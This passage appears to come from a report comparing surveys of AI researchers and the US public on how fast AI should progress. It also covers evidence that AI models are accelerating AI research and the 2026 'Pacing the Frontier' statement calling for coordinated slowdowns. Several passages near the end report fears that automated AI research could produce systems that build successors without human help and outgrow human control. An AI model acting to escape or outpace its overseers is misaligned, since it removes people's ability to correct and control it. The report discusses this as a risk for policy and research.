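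The UCL statement describes an extreme position, so someone who liked the current speed, or wanted slightly faster progress, could reasonably disagree with it. The 40% who disagreed therefore can't be compared with the 34.7% who chose a slower pace in 2023, and the apparent reversal from that survey, in which slightly more researchers chose faster than slower, may not reflect a change in opinion. The 29% who agreed falls between the 15.6% who wanted much faster progress in 2023 and the 38.4% who wanted any increase, which is roughly what one would expect if opinion had not changed.

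Unlike the pace question, the UCL statement also covers no set period and does not ask people to assume that all projects change speed together, so a respondent could agree with it out of fear of a rival. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would inflate the 29%. A survey can limit this effect by including opposing statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of the general public, paired "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" with a statement opposing such regulation, and reversed the scores for the second. Those items also measure support for a policy, which neither the UCL statement nor the pace question does.

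The UCL team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%, which matches the number analysed. The fairest comparison is probably the share of people contacted who finished, which was 5.3% for the UCL survey and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

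AI Impacts objects that O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias in their survey. The UCL team accepts that its respondents partly selected themselves. It argues, however, that AI Impacts treated researchers in the 2023 survey as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty. These criticisms apply much more to the extinction forecasts than to the pace question, which asked for no forecast.

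The UCL results include something close to the cross-tabulation missing from the AI Impacts survey. About half of respondents (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than those who did not to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). The figures don't show whether the same individuals held both views.

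Only 9% of the UCL sample thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so at least 31% disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible even though they did not hold that view.

Few researchers saw speed itself as the main problem. When the UCL team asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3,718 people gave written answers. The team classed 1.6% of the answers as about rapid development and 1.0% as about progress stalling. People who wrote about something else, such as job losses, could still have had speed in mind, and the question did not cover their lesser worries.

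*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals how soon they wanted AGI. AI safety researchers mostly wanted it "eventually, but not soon", industry professionals varied more, and there was no consensus in either group. The groups are too small to support strong conclusions about the field. The published percentages for each occupation are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, which would mean about eight safety researchers and 14 industry professionals.

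Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). That is at least 15 points above the share who chose a slower pace in 2023. However, the 2023 question covered all AI projects and had no option to stop, so the rise could reflect a real change in opinion, the narrower subject or a different kind of sample.

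### The public's view of the current pace

The American public is much less divided than the researchers were. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. It surveyed 2,140 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The published summary gives no response rate. When asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64% said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow".

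This wording is closer to the pace question than UCL's is, because it lets people say that current progress is either faster or slower than they want. The table compares the three surveys.

| Survey | Faster | Middle | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers, October 2023 | 38% wanted faster | 27% current speed | 35% wanted slower |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, researchers, mid-2024 | 29% agreed with "as quickly as possible" | about 31% neutral or no answer | about 40% disagreed |
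| Labow, US adults, September 2026 | 8% too slow | 27% about right | 64% too fast |

Researchers in 2023 and the public in 2026 were equally likely to be content with the current speed of AI progress. Their other answers differed, and support for faster progress was far more common among researchers than among the public. Part of this difference may be due to when the surveys were done rather than who answered them, because AI changed a great deal in the three years between them.

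In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, Americans wanted AI development slowed but not halted.

### What "current speed" means now

There is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development since the 2023 survey, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects some of it. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them roughly four times as productive, which is probably too high. In tests of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

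None of these figures measures how fast AI as a whole is improving. Quadrupling productivity would not quadruple progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. The median respondent to the 2022 survey thought that halving research effort would have reduced progress by 25%. If the same proportion holds in the other direction, each doubling of effort raises progress by a third. By this very rough estimate, a fourfold increase would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would still be a large change from 2023.

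Progress also seems to have been faster than the respondents expected. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training) by 2028. By 2026, AI was outperforming researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, a task that is harder to define than fine-tuning and arguably more important.

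Answers to the pace question are relative to the current speed of AI progress, so their meaning changes when that speed changes. Suppose the speed in late 2023 was 100 and a researcher's ideal was 120. That researcher would have chosen "somewhat faster". If the speed is now 150, the same ideal would lead them to choose "somewhat slower". A new survey could therefore find a large swing towards slower progress even if nobody had changed their mind about how fast AI should advance. If speed had risen but the distribution of answers had not changed, that would suggest researchers had come to accept a higher speed than they wanted in 2023.

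The period the question covers has also changed. The original five years run to October 2028, and more than three of them have passed. The same question asked in December 2026 would cover the years to December 2031. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects a turning point around the end of the decade. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. On that forecast, the original period ends around the time the speed of AI progress becomes hardest to control, while a new one would include the three years that follow.

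For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Equally cautious people could therefore answer the question about pace differently because they expect different things from the next five years.

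### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the speed of AI development. They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

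The signers wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask for progress to slow immediately. A researcher who liked the current speed, or even a faster one, could also want that option. Signers also emphasized different things in their comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest.

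The number of signatures can't show how opinion is distributed, because nobody counted the employees who read the statement and decided not to sign. As with the 2023 pause letter, there was also no way to sign for the opposite view. Some people may have held back to avoid trouble at work, and others may have signed because their colleagues had. Either side in the 2023 survey could also have produced a list this long. If the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts reached were divided like its sample, about 6,400 wanted slower progress and about 7,100 wanted faster, and each group is several times larger than the number of people who signed.

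In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). He also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise.

One objection to calls like these is that they could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains power over the government bodies meant to oversee it. In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, respondents named this as one of their top concerns about AI in general. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead, because limiting how fast anyone may improve also makes it harder for others to catch up. However, permanent outside evaluators would expose a company to scrutiny that it could otherwise avoid.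 The objection is about who sets and checks the limits, not about the pace itself, so a researcher could share it and still feel most hopeful about slower progress.

Rivalry between countries is a more direct obstacle. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement among companies and countries could be even harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

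The pace question assumed that every project would change speed together, so the 2023 answers are more relevant to a coordinated slowdown than to a pause by one company. That assumption was unrealistic in 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* requests tools meant to make it more realistic, because its signers say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Even if every major country joined, the statement would not match the pace question exactly, because it concerns the frontier of automated AI development, while the pace question covered AI as a whole. An agreement that left out one serious competitor would bring back the fear of falling behind, and some researchers who chose "slower" in 2023 might then prefer to keep going.
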